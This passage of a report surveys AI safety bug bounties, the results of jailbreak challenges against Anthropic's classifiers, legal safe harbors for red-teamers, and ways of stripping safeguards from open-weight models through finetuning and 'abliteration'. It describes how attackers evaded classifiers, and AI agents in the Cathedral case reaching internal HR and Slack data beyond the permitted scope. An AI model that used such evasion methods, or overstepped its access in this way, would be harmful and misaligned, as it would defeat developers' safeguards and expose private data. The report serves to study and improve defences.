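The largest of OpenAI's three bounties covers conventional security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced an increase in that bounty's top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company added bonuses in November 2026 and more than quadrupled its typical rewards for findings of medium severity or above.

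OpenAI's second bounty, the safety bounty, covers problems such as prompt injections that take over a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn. The third bounty is for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. In July, OpenAI made this temporary offer a continuing programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, describes the equivalent programmes at Anthropic and Google. Several of these bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder from sharing what they learn.

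| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that get answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | People with relevant experience, by application or invitation | NDA; no publication without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Unpaid | Anyone | No NDA; finders can publish after agreeing the timing |
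| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for a fixed biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | No terms in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Conventional vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Has a route to publication |
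| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of model parameters | $20,000 | Public | Has a route to publication |

Microsoft also runs an AI bounty. Mozilla's 0DIN is unusual because it accepts reports about any company's models and coordinates between the finder and the companies affected. Its form has nine compulsory fields, and it offers a route to publication but doesn't allow anonymous reports. 0DIN is the closest existing equivalent to the body Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, although the developers have not agreed to accept its judgements.

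### Why most bounties exclude harmful content

OpenAI told finders in its first bounty to report safety problems through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company explained that these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google has given a similar reason. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Google did accept reports of training data extraction and model theft, and Meta accepted reports of privacy and security problems.

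Money is probably another reason. A company that paid for every jailbreak might have to pay again each time someone reworded an old one, and its staff would have to judge how harmful each answer was. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. Such jailbreaks would otherwise be an easy way to earn money.

The special programmes avoid much of this by setting a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for instance, offered $25,000 to the first person to write one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation. OpenAI therefore knew in advance what counted as success and roughly what it would have to pay. It could also use a successful prompt to improve its classifiers.

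A fixed test also leaves out some flaws. A prompt that gets answers to four of the five questions may be extremely dangerous, but OpenAI says only that it "may" pay a smaller award for partial success. Someone who finds a jailbreak for a different kind of harm may not qualify at all.

Most of these programmes are closed to the general public. Anthropic (2025) said it made one of its bounties invite-only to give participants timely feedback. It also opened a form for reports from anyone who found a universal jailbreak for biological threats on social media or another public site. The Forum critique says that Anthropic promised to contact successful submitters within seven days but did not mention payment. Yet two specialists in the subject, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, wrote in 2026 that finders outside the bounty programmes had nowhere to report such jailbreaks safely, so either the form had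 closed by then or the pair did not know about it.

### What the bounties have found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the most detailed results. It describes two attempts to break classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the first bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were given ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. This was only a partial success, because Anthropic could not have sold the prototype, which refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

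Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and refused far fewer harmless requests, and invited the public to attack it from February 3 to 10, 2025. This time the challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

No entrant got past the classifiers on all eight questions in the first five days, but four did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two had used methods that did not meet its definition. Anthropic had offered $30,000 in prizes but paid the four a total of $55,000.

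Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in 2026, has the newest results. Attackers had been getting past the earlier version by disguising harmful material so that the question and the answer each looked harmless on its own. In the new system, a first check that uses little compute screens every conversation by examining the model's internal activity. Suspicious conversations go to a stronger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together.

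In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to break the new system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls this work red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks to test a defence, and does not say whether it paid bounties. The new system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use, so it did not resist attacks by blocking nearly everything, as the prototype had.

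### What it means when nobody finds a universal jailbreak

Participants in the public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people always found them at this average rate, there would be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours, as happened with the prototype, and a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours, as happened in 2026. The lack of a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that either system was stronger than the one in the public challenge.

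There is better evidence that the 2026 system is an improvement. Testers who attacked the classifier that reads both sides of a conversation succeeded less than half as often as before.

Assuming a constant rate is also unrealistic. All four successes in the public challenge came in the last two days, which suggests that people needed time to learn how the classifiers behaved. Participants spent an average of about 16 hours on the prototype and 11 hours on the public challenge. These tests provide little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with several months of full-time work.

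The definition of a universal jailbreak also matters, because someone who wants to build one weapon doesn't need a method that answers every question on a list. Four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but only one of them, in February 2025, had a clear universal jailbreak. Without that entry, Anthropic could truthfully have said that nobody had found one.

The public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. Normally it could update them when somebody got through and investigate people who kept triggering them.

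Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, certain attacks cut a model's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the safeguards might therefore receive bad advice, although Anthropic warns that other methods could reduce the model's abilities less.

AISI's tests suggest that enough work will usually jailbreak a model, although Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that leading models have become much harder to jailbreak. A result of "no universal jailbreak found" mainly shows how much effort has failed so far, so it should always include the hours spent, the testers' skill and the questions they had to get the model to answer.

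### Do the bounties buy silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly about non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement for its universal jailbreak bounty covers all vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", unless the company consents to publication. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Neither has a stated end date, unlike a conventional disclosure window. It is also unclear whether a finder who signs one could warn another company about the same jailbreak.

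Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign a nondisclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some jailbreakers seem to agree, and many publish on X instead. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, Hacker News users objected that its nondisclosure agreement would silence participants and that finders would have no recourse if the company rejected a report.

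A prompt that gets a model to give instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous to publish, and it stays dangerous after a fix if small changes would make it work again. That danger may justify keeping the exact prompt and the model's answers secret for a long time, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that somebody found a universal jailbreak, how severe it was, or how long the company took to respond.

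Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw. Anthropic's Fable 5 programme already has similar terms for cyberattack jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, agree a publication date with the company, and report the same jailbreak to its competitors.

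Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open about cyberattacks because the government had just forced Fable 5 off the market, while Anthropic's biology programme faced no such pressure. The timing fits, but information about biological weapons may also justify more caution, because defenders can patch software much faster than a country can prepare for a new disease. That caution would not explain a permanent ban on saying that a flaw existed.

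### Is the pay too low?

After the public challenge, Anthropic paid $55,000 to only four entrants, which is about $15 for each hour that all participants spent. The 183 people who attacked the prototype spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none earned the main prize. Finders who expect to be paid for their time would do better elsewhere, unless they are exceptionally good.

Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 by mid-2026. Independent contests also offer prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for people who jailbreak models from leading companies.

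OpenAI's safety bounty looks less generous. According to the Forum critique, the programme had made only six awards by the middle of 2026, and its average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the critique, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or the company may be rejecting reports to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

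The programme's requirement that a prompt injection work at least 50% of the time could also keep the number of awards down. It saves staff from chasing flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten would still hijack about a hundred agents if someone emailed it to a thousand people whose agents read their mail. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI reported, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case. According to the critique, however, OpenAI's programme page allows less reliable attacks if they have a high impact.

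Low pay could discourage volunteers and, worse, encourage black-market sales. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown how often such sales happen or what price would prevent them. The Fable 5 programme, the most open in the table, pays nothing.

### Machine-written reports

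Google has since had the same trouble as curl with unchecked AI-written reports. In October 2026 it stopped accepting vulnerability reports through its open-source software bounty, which had paid up to $31,337. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, writes that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google had warned in March about a surge of reports describing trivial or imaginary bugs.

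The freeze did not affect Google's bounty for AI products, and Google promised an update on the suspended programme in early 2027. Some automated reports are useful. Garland mentions that AI recently identified over 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux. A ban on AI tools would prevent discoveries like these, and it would be hard to enforce, as curl's attempt to ask people whether they had used AI shows.

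OpenAI instead raised its security rewards a month after Google's freeze. It now pays more for high-quality reports, which rewards the checking that careless submitters skip. OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. It is too early to know whether the change will reduce the number of bad reports, because a higher top prize may also tempt more people to submit speculative ones.

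Jailbreak bounties with a fixed list of questions should be easier to protect, because software can rerun the prompt and grade the answers. Anthropic did this in its public challenge, with Claude as the grader. The grader refused to assess about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic later found from its records that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions. Automatic grading therefore seems good enough for a first sort, but a person should check any result that decides a large payment.

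Open-ended reports are harder to sort, and FLARE-AI could add to that work by letting a finder send the same report to dozens of organisations at once. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts or outputs, could flood the system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, since a search for exact copies would miss most duplicates.

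## What legal protection do good-faith researchers have?

People who test a hosted model for jailbreaks usually break its terms of service, even if they report everything they find. Their main protection is a safe harbor, a promise or rule that shields researchers from legal action or account bans if they follow stated conditions. Companies write most safe harbors themselves, and many cover conventional security research but not jailbreaks.

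Nearly all safe harbors depend on "good faith". Under the US Justice Department's 2022 definition, which several companies have copied almost word for word, good-faith researchers access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make things safer.

### What a tester risks

Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account and sends a few hundred prompts to see whether a model will produce hate speech. The company's usage policy forbids this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action.

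A company can close a researcher's account without a court's permission. The researcher may then lose access to a model that unrelated projects depend on.

An AI developer could sue a researcher under either of two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It is unclear how far this applies to jailbreaks, since the jailbreaker usually has a valid account and only sends text to the model. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that a model's safeguards are such measures.

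Many CFAA violations are also crimes, as are Section 1201 violations committed wilfully and for profit. Some outputs are illegal too, whatever the tester's reason for requesting them.

Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involve ordinary software. Their main example from generative AI is the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument while defending itself in a lawsuit with a lot of money at stake, so it is weak evidence that the company would sue an independent tester, but a cautious university lawyer would still notice it.

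### Suspended accounts and deterred research

There is better evidence for account suspensions. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities.

The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from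 You".

These cases show that suspensions happen, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred from doing such research.

Researchers who went ahead with testing said they chose milder attacks or shared results only with close contacts because they did not know what a company would tolerate. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that some worry that testing a company could hurt their chances of getting a job there.

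Much of the research at the time used Meta's Llama 2, which people could download and attack without risking an account suspension. This fits the idea that suspensions deter research on hosted models, but researchers also like open weights because they can study a model's internal workings and the model doesn't change halfway through an experiment.

Researchers who lost an account often had no way to challenge the decision. Longpre and colleagues studied seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions.

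### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Both would cover research into any behaviour a company's usage policy forbids, including outputs such as hate speech that are not security flaws in the usual sense.

The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company promises not to threaten or sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as "authorized" under the CFAA, gives up any DMCA claim for bypassing its protections, and waives any terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

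The second, a technical safe harbor, covers researchers' accounts. The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, and restores their accounts if it penalises them by mistake. It also offers an open appeals process and a research access programme with independent review. It must not restrict research on the grounds that the results could be against its interests.

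In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, avoid disrupting the service and report vulnerabilities promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

Companies need to promise not to ban good-faith researchers as well as not to sue them, because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who has lost an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban is the main deterrent to research.

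### Could attackers claim the same cover?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor protects people according to what they did, which a court can examine afterwards, so an attacker caught extracting instructions for a weapon would not be protected just by claiming to be a researcher. Someone who sold a jailbreak, or used it for months without reporting it, would get no protection because they had broken the conditions.

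Whether a user reported the flaw is a good way to tell researchers from attackers in lawsuits, which take place after the event, but it works less well for account suspensions. When a company's monitoring flags an account, there may be no report yet, and the prompts could have come from either a researcher or an attacker. Waiting for a report would give a real attacker more time.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this. In the first, universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access through their own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending a request. The university or non-profit is responsible for any misuse. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on its social media data. A company could, however, choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

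The second option is to let the company suspend access first and then hear appeals under published criteria, preferably with an independent reviewer. This would be easier to introduce and would need no approved list, so it would suit finders without an institution behind them, though they would still lose access while they waited. Combining the two options seems sensible, with advance approval for long or dangerous projects and quick appeals for everyone else.

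### What companies promise

An early draft of the proposal prompted OpenAI to widen its safe harbor to research on its models' vulnerabilities and to academic work on their safety, but it was unclear exactly what the new wording covered. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* identifies the AI company Cohere as another partial exception to the industry's focus on conventional security. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" but made no explicit legal promise.

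HackerOne, which runs the reporting platforms for curl and Anthropic, has since written a standard safe harbor text that any of its customers can adopt. The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on January 20, 2026, extends the usual definition of good-faith research from security flaws to any "unintended outcome" of an AI system (HackerOne, 2026).

The table compares HackerOne's text with three developers' terms. The Anthropic column describes the company's main bug bounty as of May 2026, not its separate Fable 5 programme.

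| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2024–2026 | Cohere, 2024 | HackerOne's standard text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is authorised | Good-faith security research; Anthropic promises not to sue | Security research and, since 2024, some research on models | Stress tests and adversarial attacks on the API | Good-faith AI research, including bypassing technical protections |
| Jailbreaks | Outside the programme, but Anthropic accepts them by email | Safety bounty excludes those without a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Apparently allowed as adversarial attacks | Covered |
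| Account bans | No promise | Had an appeals process in 2024 | No known appeals process | No explicit promise |
| Publication | Only after written confirmation | Varies by programme; the biology bounty requires an NDA | Requires appropriate disclosure | No terms |

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely matches all four promises in the 2024 legal safe harbor. Companies that adopt it also commit not to report researchers for good-faith work. But it includes almost nothing from the technical safe harbor. Companies must exempt researchers from the terms they would otherwise break, which removes the usual reason for a ban, but they don't have to hear appeals or restore accounts.

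HackerOne's text protects people only from the organisation that adopts it. Suppose the school with the maths tutor adopts it, and the tutor runs on another company's model. The school can promise not to sue a pupil who reports the play trick, but the model's developer could still object.

Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Opting in does not add any systems to a company's programme, so a company could display the badge while leaving out its most important model.

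Anthropic's safe harbor applies to research done "in accordance with this Policy", which places jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic asks finders to email jailbreaks to a separate address, and a finder could reasonably wonder whether the safe harbor covers those reports. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows its rules, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, as Meta did in 2024.

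HackerOne advises against leaving the company to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, it recommends looking to common best practices, and it opposes withdrawing protection afterwards without clear evidence of bad faith. Even an honest company has a stake in the decision when a report embarrasses it. IBM (2025) goes beyond the usual definition of good faith by requiring researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A broad reading of "harm" could include bad publicity.

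The publication rules also give the company a lot of control. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. But they must not tell anyone else that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. The 90-day period in the 2024 proposal would prevent an indefinite wait.

OpenAI's safety bounty may cover some jailbreaks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them. This makes payment possible, but a tester has to start work before knowing how OpenAI will classify the result.

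Companies have written clearer promises for ordinary software. GitHub states that research within its bounty rules is authorised under the CFAA, the DMCA and a Californian computer crime law. It also promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to the police. Naming the laws is useful because liability under the CFAA depends on whether access was authorised. Anthropic promises not to sue but does not call the research authorised, so its promise would probably protect researchers less against prosecution.

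### What the law protects

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking CFAA charges over good-faith security research. This followed years of campaigning by security professionals, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

The policy helps a finder who breaks into an AI company's servers through a conventional bug and reports it. It is less certain to help someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist answers, because the definition refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability". HackerOne asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

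The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. The department can change it without Congress because it is a statement of how prosecutors will behave. Longpre and colleagues thought that guaranteeing protection from criminal charges might require a statute.

One petition asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law for research into bias in generative AI, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the US Copyright Office to extend its exemption for security research to AI safety research. Such an exemption would protect researchers from one kind of lawsuit, but an AI company could still close their accounts.

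The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published recommendations on national disclosure policies in April 2022, and HackerOne says its security safe harbor follows them. The UK's Ministry of Defence offers researchers a safe harbor for its own systems. Neither step changes the criminal law that would apply to someone testing another party's model.

### Child sexual abuse material

The hardest case is an image generator that may produce sexual images of children, because a researcher who saves or sends the evidence may be committing a crime. In some jurisdictions, knowingly asking a model for such content can itself be illegal, even as part of a test.

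A company's safe harbor is a promise not to sue, so it has no effect on a criminal prosecution. The Justice Department's policy doesn't protect researchers from prosecution for what they possess, because it concerns only computer access.

A finder can sometimes report a problem without producing an image, for instance that a model's training data contains illegal material or that its filter ignores certain harmless test words. Such indirect evidence can't show how the model would respond to a real request. Developers have the same difficulty when they want to check their own safeguards.

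Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for testing illegal outputs and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for it. A narrow permission for named organisations seems safer than a general defence of good faith, because anyone caught with illegal images could claim to have been testing a model. The narrow permission would exclude independent finders, but they could report their suspicions to an authorised organisation.

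### The Cathedral dispute

A dispute in October 2026 tested the limits of good faith, though it involved ordinary business software rather than a flaw in a model. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems while working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral said the agents found a way in within 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

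The agents got in through software from other companies, used for tasks such as sales and administration. Cathedral's draft report describes access to salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said they never reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

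*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives Anthropic's side in more detail. Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the risk to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice for security research.

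Both could be right about the data. Anthropic's May terms allow researchers to exploit a vulnerability only as far as they need to prove that it exists. Researchers must also avoid the content of any communications, except by accident. Cathedral knew that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models, so a person or an agent had presumably read some of them. Reading a few messages might be the minimum needed to convince a sceptical company, but doing so on purpose would still break the second rule, assuming it had not changed by October.

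The outside software also makes the legal position less clear, because Anthropic's terms cover tests of "Anthropic's systems" and Anthropic can't give permission to attack a supplier's. Neither side has named the suppliers or the vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether the agents attacked a supplier directly or only misused its connection to Anthropic.

Cathedral's motives might also count against it, because Anthropic requires researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and people familiar with the matter said it wanted to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. But most researchers also hope for money, publicity or a better job, and a strict reading of "sole purpose" would exclude them, so it is fairer to judge researchers by how they behaved.

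The accusation that Cathedral did not disclose all its activity is the most serious, if true. A company can't repair the damage or warn the people affected without knowing what an intruder did. Cathedral could answer the accusation by giving a neutral reviewer complete logs of its agents' actions, which Anthropic could compare with its own records.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. But a researcher can be right about a vulnerability and still break the rules while looking for it, and Anthropic's terms give it sole authority to decide whether Cathedral keeps its legal protection.

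## Why can released weights not be patched?

In the cases described so far, companies could repair their models because the models ran on their own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't alter the copies people have downloaded, screen the requests sent to those copies, ban a user or withdraw the model, and it usually doesn't know who has a copy. CBS News covered the problem in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

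In June 2026 the US government got Claude Fable 5 taken offline by giving one company 90 minutes to act. Two months later the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once people had downloaded GLM-5.3, no order to Z.ai could remove it from their machines. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls to reduce the risks of open models, but only at certain chokepoints.

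People also build new models from published weights, for example by finetuning them on medical records or legal documents. These new models usually inherit the original's flaws. If the developer later corrects the original, the new models stay as they were until their owners rebuild them from the corrected version.

A file of weights does nothing until a program loads and runs it, and bugs in that program can be fixed without changing the weights. For example, a Pickle file can contain hidden code that runs when someone opens it, which is an ordinary software vulnerability. The maintainers of the loading program can release a fixed version, as curl did.

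### Is the operator the victim or the attacker?

Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same open-weight model as an email assistant, and a finder discovers a prompt injection that makes the model forward private messages. The developer trains a corrected version, and 700 organisations switch to it, which protects most of the targets. Outsiders can still attack the other 300, but those organisations have a strong incentive to switch too.

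Now suppose the flaw is that the model will help write ransomware, and a criminal runs one of the 1,000 copies. The criminal can keep using the old file whether 700 or all 999 of the other copies are updated.

A corrected version therefore fixes the problem when an outsider attacks the operator, but it is close to useless when the operator misuses the model, because the operator can keep the old version. The first case resembles ordinary software, although updates may spread more slowly, because an organisation that has finetuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one and test the result. The second has no close equivalent in the curl example, because curl users have no reason to keep an old copy in order to exploit its flaws against themselves.

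### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Refusal training comes later, is much shorter and mostly leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who called this kind of change a "wrapper". Someone who has the weights can quickly bring back the old abilities by training the model a little more, this time to answer rather than refuse.

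Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that finetuning could remove a model's safeguards, and that even harmless training examples could weaken them. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. When they removed that part, models became much more willing to answer (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Hobbyists call the resulting models "abliterated".

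A company that offers finetuning as a hosted service can at least inspect the examples its customers submit, but it can't do so when people finetune open weights on computers the company doesn't control.

### Measurements on recent models

In *TamperBench*, the broadest recent test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and tampering. An automatic grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing answers.

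Tampering can also damage a model so badly that it complies with requests but answers them poorly. The team therefore counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, one model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the condition, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These are small models by current standards, but larger size didn't seem to help. In a shorter experiment, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 after finetuning on just 64 harmful examples.

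Harmless finetuning raised the scores too, though by much less. A company that trains an open model on its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to, and may not notice unless it tests them again.

GLM-5.3 is a much stronger model than any of these. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security organisations early access. The delay doesn't seem to have made the safeguards much stronger. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker adds that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions.

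The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so they had an interest in this comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides some independent evidence on the previous version. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

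Open models are also catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap persists, the safeguards on a hosted model will keep a given hacking skill away from criminals for about half a year, until an open model has it too.

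### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can't repair weights after release, so some researchers try to build in safeguards beforehand that are hard to remove. They call this property tamper resistance and usually measure it by the number of finetuning steps an attacker needs to remove the safeguards. Each step adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples.

One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's finetuning during training and adjusts the model so that the attack works less well. Hossain and colleagues found that a model's worst-case harmfulness score was 0.76 with this defence and 0.88 without it. But the defended model scored only 18% on the general test, against about 45% for the undefended one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. The defended model was still unsafe, and few developers would release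 a model whose general performance had fallen that much.

The team also applied seven defences to three models each. None of the 21 resulting models withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. Some defences worked against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. The best result cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but against the full-strength version of the same attack, that defence left scores of at least 0.82.

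Published claims about such defences therefore call for caution. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. A team that invents a defence has less reason than outsiders to search hard for the settings that break it.

### Filtering the training data

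Developers can instead keep the model from learning dangerous material. An attacker then has to train it on the subject, which should take far longer than getting it to output what it has already learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a language model to collect key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the stricter version of the filter, they removed every match, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a classifier to review the matches during the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

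The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and in one format they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

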